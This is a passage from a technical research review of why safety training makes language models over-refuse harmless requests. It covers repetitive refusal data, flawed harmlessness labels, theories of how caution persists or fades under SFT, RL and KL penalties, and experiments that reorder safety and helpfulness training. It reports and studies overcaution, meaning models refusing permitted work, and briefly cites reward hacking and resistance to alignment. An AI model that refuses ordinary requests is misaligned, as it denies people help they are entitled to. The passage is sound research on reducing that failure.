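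Llama-3.1-70B began to refuse many more harmless prompts after about 2,000 training pairs. Near 4,000, its refusal rate passed 20% on both the full OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Most of the improvement in safety had come within the first 2,000 pairs, so the later ones increased over-refusal while adding little safety. Llama-3.1-8B stayed fairly stable in that range, but with 50,000 pairs its refusal rates reached 35% on the full set and 70% on the hard one. Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable even with 100,000 pairs.

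The two Llama models are difficult to compare because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used different settings for large and small models. The 70B model had a learning rate ten times higher than the 8B model's, but it processed 64 pairs per update instead of eight. Four thousand pairs therefore gave the larger model about 63 large updates and the smaller one 500 small ones. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B make a fairer comparison because they are similar in size and had the same settings. Their very different responses must come mainly from the models themselves, including their earlier training, or from the pairs, which the researchers built separately for each model. A model's history may therefore affect how easily it becomes over-cautious, but the comparison doesn't show which part of that history matters.

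Taking every preferred answer from another model may have worsened the over-refusal here. Index SLM's developers found that DPO can inflate a model's refusal rate when it trains on refusals that are improbable under that model.

### Repetitive refusals

Refusals tend to be much more alike than ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues compared three public safety datasets with a sample of general instruction data, using about 100,000 answers from each. They measured how hard the answers' tokens were to predict (entropy) and what share of two-token sequences were distinct.

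| Answers from | Entropy | Distinct two-token sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 9.18 | 4.8 |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 10.3 |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 11.11 | 15.2 |
| Tülu 3, general part | 12.05 | 20.5 |

If the entropy is in bits, WildJailbreak's value is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 580 tokens, compared with about 4,200 for the general data. In their summary, Liu and colleagues use the WildJailbreak figures to represent all safety data. This exaggerates the gap, although all three safety sets are less varied than the general data.

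Liu and colleagues argue that this repetition distorts the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They found the main directions in which these numbers vary from prompt to prompt. As the share of safety data grew, one of these directions moved further from its position in a model trained without safety data. In their account, safety data causes false refusals by concentrating the variation in too few directions.

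They then added a term to the training objective. Scores on XSTest, where higher means fewer false refusals, rose from 0.51 to 0.86 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.56 to 0.89 for an 8B model. But their explanation of why the term works is contradictory. They describe it in one place as penalizing concentration and in another as encouraging it, and their formula rewards concentration. If concentration caused false refusals, the term should have increased them. Their experiments also never varied how repetitive the safety data was while holding its share fixed, so they don't show that repetition is the cause.

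Kim and Kim ran that kind of experiment, changing only the form of the safety answers. The table compares the two forms described earlier with five others, all for Llama-3.1-8B. MaliciousInstruct is a set of harmful prompts, so low compliance is better there.

| Form of the safety answers | XSTest safe prompts, complied (%) | OKTest, complied (%) | MaliciousInstruct, complied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
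| Stock refusal, then reason | 39 | 41 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44 | 46 | 4 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 44 | 2 |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55 | 55 | 2 |
| Reason, then stock refusal at the end | 60 | 54 | 4 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 6 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80 | 72 | 5 |

The second row is the most surprising. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every safety answer lowered the XSTest score by 27 points, compared with 32 for the stock refusal, even though the phrase contains no refusal. A likely reason is that the model easily learns to produce any fixed opening when a prompt looks suspicious, and a warning then follows. Varying the refusals helped, but only about half as much as removing them.

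Kim and Kim also tested whether refusals attach to particular words. They trained five versions of the model, each on data in which the stock refusal appeared only in answers to prompts containing one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". Each version complied less with harmless prompts containing its own word. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in the four versions that targeted other words, so most of the drop was not specific to that word. Across the five words, compliance was 6 to 17 percentage points lower in the targeted version than in the other four. This moderate effect, measured on 50 prompts per word, fits the idea that refusals spread through shared surface features.

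The advantage of giving reasons also held for the other base models and with larger sets of safety examples. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 20% on average after training on reasons alone and 21% when the training responses also included the stock refusal, so the stock refusal added no protection against these prompts.

### Poor examples of harmlessness

Badly labeled safety data can also cause over-refusal. For the harmless part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two replies. The other reply counted as harmless. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the replies that had counted as harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations. Another 44.5% were useless, for example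 because the model repeated the question or didn't understand it, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older base models on the data, using SFT on the preferred answers followed by DPO. When trained on only the helpful part, the models refused about 0.1% of safe XSTest prompts. Adding the harmless part raised the refusal rate to 34% for GPT-2 Large, 26% for OPT 2.7B and 16% for Pythia 2.8B. The phrase search also counted replies such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand", so some of these refusals were failures to understand. A model can learn that habit directly from the useless replies that workers had preferred.

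Refusal rates also varied with the group mentioned in the prompt. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Chehbouni and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate some identity terms with harm, because terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the training data than in the helpful part. When they removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2 Large's overall refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%, although Pythia's rose slightly.

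### Which kind of harshness these studies test

Bianchi et al. and Liu et al. varied the share of safety data. Kim and Kim varied uniformity and provide the cleanest evidence that one form of harshness causes over-refusal by itself. Garcia-Gasulla et al. varied the number of preference pairs, which comes closest to a stronger penalty because more pairs mean more updates away from unsafe answers. Chehbouni et al. tested flawed labels, a separate problem from harshness. None of them varied an explicit penalty for harmful output, and none followed the refusal training with a separate helpfulness stage to see how much over-refusal would remain.

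## What theory predicts about later training

Elasticity and alignment dynamics both suggest that a separate helpfulness stage after refusal training would quickly remove most of a model's caution. A simple model of RL suggests that caution can last a long time on prompts the language model almost always refuses. The reference model could also make caution last, because it can keep the trained model near a cautious starting point however long training continues.

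### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. It includes resistance, where a pretrained model is hard to move from its original behaviour, and rebound, where a fine-tuned model returns quickly to that behaviour when researchers train it the other way.

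Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. Storing a token takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gave it probability $p$, so a token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore compresses it well. They assume that a model has room to learn only part of its data, and that what it learns is an average over all its datasets, weighted by size. Pretraining text dominates that average.

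They conclude that a small amount of new data changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset, in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, compression of the safety data should get worse about 10,000 times faster than compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

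The proof doesn't support this conclusion. Ji and colleagues define their measure as a constant minus the code length, so a higher value means better compression, but they interpret a higher value as worse. Taken literally, their result is that new data improves compression of both datasets. The proof also describes a model that learns all its data together, so the order of training isn't part of the calculation. If the proof were correct, it would suggest that only the total mix of data matters.

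Their experiments are better evidence. To test resistance, they saved three copies of a model at successive points in one SFT run and collected each copy's answers. They trained the copies on one another's answers, both forwards (an earlier copy on a later copy's answers) and backwards (a later copy on an earlier copy's answers). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and last copies trained on safety data, the loss for Llama-3-8B was 0.228 backwards and 0.271 forwards, but for Llama-2-7B the two were almost equal (0.285 and 0.288). The two directions use different target texts, so a lower loss may only mean that the earlier copy's answers were easier to predict.

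Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off, and it was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared in a similar test on film reviews, both when the second stage used DPO and when the models were trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second.

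Pretrained models have little tendency to refuse, so elasticity predicts that a small safety stage is easy to undo and that over-refusal will fade along with safety. The effects of a harsher stage that uses more data should fade even faster at first. However, Ji and colleagues reversed the safety training with unsafe answers, which oppose it much more directly than ordinary helpful answers do.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly, a public instruction dataset, selected by how much each would change the model's weights. The success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.2% to 15.1% after training on the examples that would cause the largest changes, but only to 4.9% after training on those that would cause mid-sized changes. The large-change examples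 also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model, as elasticity predicts.

Many of the large-change examples had a short target answer where the chat model would have written a long one. A full answer to a harmless question that the model refuses also differs greatly from what the model would have written. Helpfulness data that targets such questions should therefore undo caution faster than data the model already handles well. The evidence that large-change examples push the weights back towards their pretrained values is weaker. Bach and colleagues found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

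### Alignment dynamics

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how fast a behaviour changes at each training step. Their alignment score $S$ is the probability that the model gives an answer of the desired kind, such as a safe one. In the simplest case the answer is a single token and adjusting one token's score has no effect on the others (an "identity kernel"). One small SFT step then changes the score by

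$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,q_i \;-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_i$ is the share of the training data in which token $i$ is the correct answer. The model chooses token $i$ with probability $a_i$ when it gives a desired answer and $b_i$ when it gives an undesired one.

Huang and colleagues call the first sum the driving force. It is positive when the training data resembles the desired answers and negative when it resembles the undesired ones. The other two terms are the rebound force. They arise because SFT raises the probability of the training answers by lowering the probability of whatever the model currently predicts, and the most concentrated predictions lose the most probability.

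The sum of $a_i^2$ measures this concentration. It is 1 if the model always refuses with the same token and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. Suppose that $S$ is 0.9 and that the undesired answers are spread evenly over 20 tokens, so the sum of $b_i^2$ is 0.05. The rebound force is then −0.895 for the model that always uses the same token and −0.085 for the one that chooses among ten. If later training has nothing to do with safety, the driving force is close to zero and the same-token refusals disappear about ten times faster than the varied ones.

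The formula has no term for the pretrained model. The rebound force is zero when $S/(1-S)$ equals the sum of $b_i^2$ divided by the sum of $a_i^2$. If the two kinds of answer are equally concentrated, the force is zero at $S = 0.5$, whatever the model did before fine-tuning. The simple case therefore explains why uniform behaviour is fragile, but not why a model would return to its original behaviour in particular.

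Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base models that had been trained only briefly to follow instructions. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers to harmful prompts, varying the number of steps, and then trained them on unsafe answers. Safety quickly returned to its starting level no matter how long the first stage had lasted.

They also compared four kinds of safe answer to the same harmful prompts: one fixed refusal, ten refusal templates, ordinary safe answers from another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Among models that started the second stage equally safe, those trained on less varied answers lost their safety sooner. This happened whether the second stage used unsafe answers or Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. The Alpaca test is the closest of these experiments to refusal training followed by helpfulness training.

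This result counts against the hypothesis that harsh training leaves lasting caution, at least when "harsh" means uniform refusals. Kim and Kim found that uniform refusals cause more over-refusal, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that such refusals also fade sooner. However, Huang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues scored how safe or how positive the models' answers were, and Bach and colleagues measured attacks, so none of them measured over-refusal. A model could start answering harmful prompts again while still refusing some harmless ones.

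Huang and colleagues did find a lasting effect of early training. After the second stage had brought safety back to within half a percentage point of its starting level, they trained the models on the safe answers again. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned faster. They call this the rehearsal priming effect, and they also found it for film-review sentiment and broadly harmful behaviour.

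They also measured the probability that Gemma-2-2B assigned to the first-stage answers after its safety had returned to the starting level. In one run, the typical probability per token was 25% for the starting model, 32% after 128 first-stage steps and 35% after 1,024 (average log-probabilities of −1.38, −1.15 and −1.04). The starting model had no second-stage training, so part of the first increase may come from the second stage, which used similar material. The smaller increase between 128 and 1,024 steps is better evidence of a trace of the first stage.

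For over-refusal, the equivalent result would be a model that answers harmless questions normally but becomes over-cautious again after a small amount of new refusal training. This latent trace would be the weakest kind of lasting effect. Huang and colleagues' full formula applies only to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on limited data while the similarities between prompts stay roughly stable.

### Entrenchment under RL

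SFT trains a model on the right answer, so it can raise the probability of an answer the model almost never gives. RL can only reward answers the model writes, so if early training makes a model refuse a harmless question nearly every time, later RL will have very few helpful answers to reward.

A toy model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a language model can either answer a harmless prompt or refuse it, and it answers with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is an adjustable number and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. SFT on the helpful answer raises $z$ at a rate of $1-p$, which is close to 1 when the model nearly always refuses. RL with a reward of 1 for answering and 0 for refusing raises $z$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is close to 0 in the same case.

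Let $o = (1-p)/p$ be the starting odds of a refusal. Adding up the time spent at each value of $z$ gives the time needed to reach $p = 0.5$ with a learning rate of 1:

$$T_{\text{SFT}} = \ln o + 1 - \frac{1}{o}, \qquad T_{\text{RL}} = 2\ln o + o - \frac{1}{o}$$

SFT time grows with the logarithm of the odds, while RL time grows roughly in proportion to the odds. The table also includes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of RL. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

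| Later training | Time from $p = 0.1$ | Time from $p = 0.001$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.1 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| RL on expected reward | 13.3 | 1,013 | 76 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 5.3 | 63 | 12 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 6.4 | 387 | 60 |

The ratios between recovery times matter more than the times themselves, because developers choose a different learning rate for each method. With SFT, a model that answers once in a thousand tries takes less than three times as long to recover as one that answers once in ten. With expected-reward RL, it takes 76 times as long.

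The GRPO figures use formulas from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the update when success is rare, which helps a great deal if the group is large enough to include a success. At $p = 0.001$, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a helpful answer. In every other group, all eight rewards are 0, and because they don't differ, the update is zero.

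### How hard early training gets the model there

Early training must first push $p$ down to 0.001 to produce lasting caution. Suppose the model treats the harmless prompt exactly like a harmful one it resembles, an extreme case of the gradient similarity described earlier. SFT on refusals then lowers $z$ at a rate of $p$, so progress slows as compliance becomes rare. Moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.001 takes about 1,005 units of time, while SFT on helpful answers reverses the change in 7.9 units. In this toy model, doubling a long refusal stage adds only about 0.7 units to the SFT recovery time. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that safety quickly returned to its starting level however long the first stage had lasted. If the later stage were RL, doubling the refusal stage would roughly double the recovery time.

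A larger penalty also makes the model cautious faster. If RL subtracts $c$ for each harmful answer, $z$ falls at a rate of $c\,p(1-p)$. With $c = 9$, $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.001 in 113 units, but raising it back to 0.5 with a later reward of 1 for helpful answers still takes 1,013 units. A heavy early penalty can therefore quickly produce caution that takes much longer to remove, which is the mechanism the hypothesis depends on.

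GRPO would weaken this mechanism. If a prompt has only two possible rewards, 0 and $-c$, GRPO cancels $c$ when it divides by the standard deviation, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The penalty's size would matter again if answers could also get rewards in between.

### Evidence for and against entrenchment

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version of the RL result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The expected update for a prompt becomes very small when the rewards for the model's answers barely vary, even if all the rewards are poor. For a simple linear model, they prove that RL needs time at least on the order of $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, while SFT needs time at most on the order of $\ln(1/s)$. In the toy model $s^2 = p(1-p)$, so $1/s^2$ is about 1,000 when $p$ is 0.001.

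They give reversing an existing behaviour as one case where this can happen. The problem depends on variation in reward, not in wording, so a model that phrases its refusals in many ways could still have it if every refusal scores 0.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty comes only from failing to sample good answers. They trained small networks on classification tasks in which some examples later needed a label the network had learned to give low probability. The tasks had few enough labels that they could compute the exact expected update without sampling. RL still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while SFT learned them quickly.

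In tests with the older language models GPT-2 and T5, three of seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts with this problem. On one of them, NarrativeQA, RL alone reached an average reward of 0.10, while SFT followed by RL reached 0.54. Raising the learning rate, making sampling more random or adding a bonus for varied predictions didn't help, but a short SFT stage did. When SFT used only 1% of the examples and 40% of the usual steps, the later RL stage reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT.

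The most important limit on the entrenchment argument is that developers often run SFT before RL, and a small number of helpful answers to questions the model over-refuses could raise $p$ enough for RL to work. Entrenchment is more likely if the harsh training comes after the last SFT stage, or if the SFT data contains few prompts of the kind the model refuses.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common. Bay and Yearick calculated from Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would produce no update. Even with groups of 64, the figure was 17%. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which a model failed all eight attempts at a problem, so GRPO provided no training signal. The paper's proposed method still provides one, because a teacher with information about what went wrong guides the model.

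DAPO, another RL method, discards groups whose answers all get the same reward and samples more. This avoids wasted updates, but at $p = 0.001$ it would take about 1,000 answers to find one useful group. If developers limit sampling, training may skip the harmless questions that the model always refuses.

The same problem can arise when developers use RL to make a model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* points out that a model might respond unsafely to many difficult prompts every time, which would leave no contrast between safe and unsafe answers to learn from. To get more safe answers to reward, the researchers gave the model a safety instruction during training and removed it for testing. Developers could try the same thing with an over-cautious model by telling it during training to help with harmless requests.

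Research on entropy gives more mixed support. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and RL often reduces it by rewarding answers the model already favours. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), low entropy also limits the size of later updates. A long RL stage that rewards refusals could therefore leave a model with little ability to try other responses.

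Whether entropy collapses during reinforcement learning depends on the algorithm. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that it collapses under GRPO, while DAPO and the related method GSPO tend to preserve it. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) keeps entropy at a chosen level by rejecting some sampled answers, and finds that models then keep improving for longer. None of this work measured refusals.

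The toy model also treats each prompt separately, whereas training a real model on one prompt affects how it responds to others. If a model always refuses some harmless questions but answers similar ones, rewarding those answers may also teach it to answer the questions it refuses. Entrenchment is therefore most plausible when the model refuses a whole group of related questions.

A model's over-refusal rate doesn't show whether RL can reduce it. A model with a rate of 40% might refuse each question 40% of the time, in which case fewer than 2% of its groups of eight sampled answers would have identical rewards. Or it might always refuse two questions in five and always answer the rest, in which case every group would have identical rewards. RL could quickly improve the first model but would have no differences in reward to learn from in the second. Researchers can tell the two apart by sampling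 several answers to each prompt.

### The reference model as an anchor

RL's penalty on moving away from the reference model is usually called the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the best possible result of training with this penalty as the reference model tilted towards high-reward answers. In that result, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with a probability of exactly zero under the reference can therefore never appear.

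With only two possible answers, this gives

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p^*$ are the probabilities of a helpful answer under the reference and after training, and $\Delta r$ is the extra reward for helping. If $\Delta r$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, a reference that answers 10% of the time leads to a model that answers 94% of the time. A reference that answers 0.1% of the time leads to one that answers only 13% of the time.

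Entrenchment slows recovery, but the anchor to the reference model limits how far the model can recover, however long training continues. A larger reward for helping or a weaker penalty raises that limit. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model with the very cautious reference ends up answering 96% of the time.

DPO ties the model less tightly to the reference model. If every training pair prefers the helpful answer to the refusal, the loss keeps falling as the log-odds of helping rise above the reference model's. In the two-answer case, a rise of 6.9 takes the chance of a helpful answer from 0.1% to 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss at that point is still 0.41, so training continues to push the model towards helping. A short DPO stage may still end before the model has moved very far.

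Some developers reset the reference during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL penalty can come to dominate as training goes on, which shrinks the updates. Its solution is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model and restart the optimizer, which keeps track of past updates. In the two-answer case, each reset lets the model move by another $\Delta r/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the model that stopped at 13% would reach 96% in the next round.

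A reset removes the anchor only if the new reference is less cautious than the old one. Plaut's setup creates the anchor because it uses the safety-trained model as the reference for the helpfulness stage. Using a model from before the safety stage would remove the anchor, but would also pull the model away from refusing harmful requests. Resetting after some helpfulness training is a compromise, because the new reference includes both the safety training and some of the recovery. Resetting doesn't solve the sampling problem, though. If the model still answers only once in a thousand tries, RL has almost no answers to reward, whatever the reference is.

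*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets worked better than weaker penalties, whether $\beta$ was low from the beginning or fell in each round. In theory, the falling schedule and the resets lead to the same final model if every round runs to completion. The paper attributes the advantage of resets to keeping each round close to the good answers found in the previous one. It tested how well models scored on a reward model, not whether they recovered from over-refusal.

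Not all RL has this anchor. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two methods for training reasoning models, leave out the KL penalty. Models trained this way could still have the entrenchment problem.

### Rival predictions

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing only the later stage. If over-refusal lasts under RL but disappears under SFT on the same prompts, that would support entrenchment. If it lasts under RL until they reset the reference or remove the KL penalty, the anchor is the more likely cause. If it disappears quickly under every method, elasticity and alignment dynamics are better explanations.

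| | Elasticity | Alignment dynamics | RL entrenchment | Reference anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal after helpfulness training | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears | Lasts on prompts the model nearly always refuses | Lasts while the reference is cautious |
| Which stage matters most | The last, judging by the experiments | The last | The first, if it makes one response very rare | The one that produced the reference |
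| Effect of a longer safety stage | Faster loss of caution at first | Same return, but faster relearning | Slower recovery | More caution remains if the reference is more cautious |
| Effect of uniform refusals | No clear prediction | Caution fades sooner | Slower recovery only if helpful answers become rarer | More caution remains only if the reference refuses more |
| Effect of a heavier penalty | No clear prediction | Not covered, since the theory is about SFT | Recovery takes longer, though less so under GRPO | More caution remains if the reference refuses more |
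| What should remove the caution | A small amount of contrary training | SFT on contrary or even unrelated data | A short SFT stage with helpful answers | A less cautious reference, a weaker penalty or a larger reward |
| Trace after behaviour recovers | None | Faster return of caution after new refusal training | None | None, unless the old reference is used again |

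## Experiments that reverse the order of safety and helpfulness training

Researchers can test these explanations by giving copies of one model the same two training stages in opposite orders. Several studies have done this, but none combined harsh refusal training with ordinary helpfulness training and then counted refusals of harmless requests. Their main results conflict. In one study, most of the effect of safety training survived later helpfulness training. In another, 100 steps of training on science questions cut a model's accuracy on a safety task from 98% to 55%.

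### Agents that stayed cautious

Plaut studied agents, models that carry out a task by calling tools over several steps. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 requests in which another language model simulates the tools' output. In one request, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say what the new dose should be. A judge model gives each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

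The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Their developers' safety training hadn't prepared them for this kind of task. They usually acted at the first opportunity, as did 15 other open models, and their average safety score was only 1.35. Plaut therefore had to make them cautious before testing whether the caution would last.

Two judges (Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini) scored 3,888 attempts by 27 models to produce the training data. Each DPO pair consisted of two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. The safety data preferred the safer attempt, and the helpfulness data preferred the more helpful one. Plaut trained each model on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, and on both in each order, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Half of the 144 tasks were used for training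 and the other half for testing, with a different split for each of three random seeds. Each model was trained on one judge's scores and tested by the other judge.

The persistence of safety training is

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ is the model trained only on safety, $H$ is the one trained only on helpfulness, and $S,H$ is the one trained on safety and then on helpfulness. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training completely reversed the safety training, and a value of 1 means that it had no effect on safety. With β at 0.05, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.50 after helpfulness training alone, 2.46 after safety training alone and 2.39 after safety followed by helpfulness. Its persistence was therefore $(2.39 - 1.50)/(2.46 - 1.50)$, or about 0.93.

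Across the four models, safety persistence averaged 0.84 at both β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. It ranged from 0.64 for NeMo to 1.05 for Qwen, both at β = 0.1. A value above 1 means that the second stage made the model slightly safer, which is probably noise. Helpfulness persistence, measured when safety training came second, averaged 0.11 and 0.04, respectively, and ranged from −0.21 to 0.40. Larger added matrices gave similar averages for safety, 0.80 and 0.92.

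### Both orders on one scale

These figures suggest that safety training lasts and helpfulness training doesn't. They don't show whether order matters, because one is a share of a safety gain and the other is a share of a helpfulness gain. That requires comparing both sequences on the same score. The table averages Plaut's results over the four models and two judges.

| Training | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
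|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released models) | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 | 1.97 | 1.71 |

Training in either order produced models close to the safety-only model. Models trained on safety first were slightly safer than those trained on helpfulness first at β = 0.05 and slightly less safe at β = 0.1. Individually, three of the four models were safer with safety first at β = 0.05, but only Llama was at β = 0.1.

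The safety-first models were slightly more helpful on average than the helpfulness-first ones at both settings. This was true of all four models at β = 0.1 and two of them at β = 0.05. If early safety training left a special kind of caution, the safety-first models should have been less helpful.

The closest match in the invented example at the start of this report is the column where only the mix matters. Safety training outweighed helpfulness training regardless of order, so moving it to the end would not have produced more helpful agents. The "both at once" row also supports this, although its training data had far fewer pairs and ranked attempts by the average of the two scores, rather than shuffling the two datasets together.

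### Why helpfulness training changed so little

Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but hasn't ruled it out, and the average scores give some reason to suspect it. The released models averaged 2.22 before helpfulness training and 2.21 after. Llama's score fell by 0.31, and the other three rose by 0.06 to 0.13. The released models may have had little room to improve, since they already tended to complete tasks, but the safety-trained models had much more room and still gained only about 0.14.

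The rule for choosing pairs may explain this. Helpfulness scores run from 0 to 3, and the two attempts in a pair had to differ by at least 2 points, so the rejected attempt always scored 0 or 1. An agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options, without acting, typically scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Such an attempt could be preferred but never rejected, so the helpfulness data never trained the models directly against asking first. The safety data did train directly against the released models' habit of acting at once, which typically scores 0 or 1 for safety.

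The same scoring limits what we can conclude from the result about over-refusal. Before safety training, Qwen guessed the new metformin dose and overwrote the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. Afterwards it asked the user to confirm the dose, which scored 3 for safety but only 2 for helpfulness, though most people would call the change an improvement. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so the helpfulness data could train against refusals, but Plaut doesn't report how many of the remaining low helpfulness scores came from refusing and how many from asking.

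Plaut rejects another possible cause, the penalty for moving away from the safety-trained reference model, because the safety stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models much more. Halving β, which weakens the penalty, also left average persistence at 0.84. A weaker penalty should make the second stage more effective, but it also makes the first stage more effective, so this result isn't decisive. The comparison with the safety stage shows that the penalty allows large changes when the training data strongly favors them, but not how much the penalty matters when the data favors them weakly.

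Across all the trained models, safer models tended to be less helpful, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Models moved along roughly the same line whether they were trained on safety first, helpfulness first, or both at once. Better behaviour was possible, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored about 2.5 for helpfulness and between 2.2 and 2.5 for safety, and the training data included its attempts. Plaut leaves open whether DPO, too little data or something about the two goals kept the smaller models from learning to behave that well.

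### Safety tasks that later training erased

An older experiment on Llama 2 gave nearly the opposite result. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the 7B base model on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders. Each stage was 100 steps of SFT, with about 2,240 training examples for most tasks. Its measure of forgetting was the drop in accuracy on the first task after training on the second, averaged over three seeds.

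The capability tasks were ARC (multiple-choice school science), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice common sense) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no). One safety task, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions that can elicit answers based on stereotypes. In another, the model labels ToxiGen statements as toxic or not. In the third, SaFeRDialogues, the model learns to respond gracefully when someone points out that it has said something unsafe.

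In the table, the first number in each cell is how many points of safety accuracy the model lost when safety training came first. The second is how many points of capability accuracy it lost when capability training came first.

| Safety task | With ARC | With CommonsenseQA | With CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 43.45 / 1.02 | 46.85 / 16.87 | 13.52 / 7.37 |
| ToxiGen | 6.87 / 0.10 | 3.98 / −0.05 | 38.05 / 9.29 |
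| SaFeRDialogues | 3.21 / 0.38 | 0.84 / −0.03 | 4.36 / −1.00 |

The model forgot more of the safety task in all nine pairs, losing an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8. Comparing safety accuracy alone supports the same conclusion, since it was higher in all nine pairs when the safety task came last. For example, BBQ accuracy was 97.65% when BBQ came after ARC and 54.56% when it came before.

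Ung and colleagues explain this by the sharpness of the minimum that training reaches. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped like a bowl. If later training moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the first task's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} C\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

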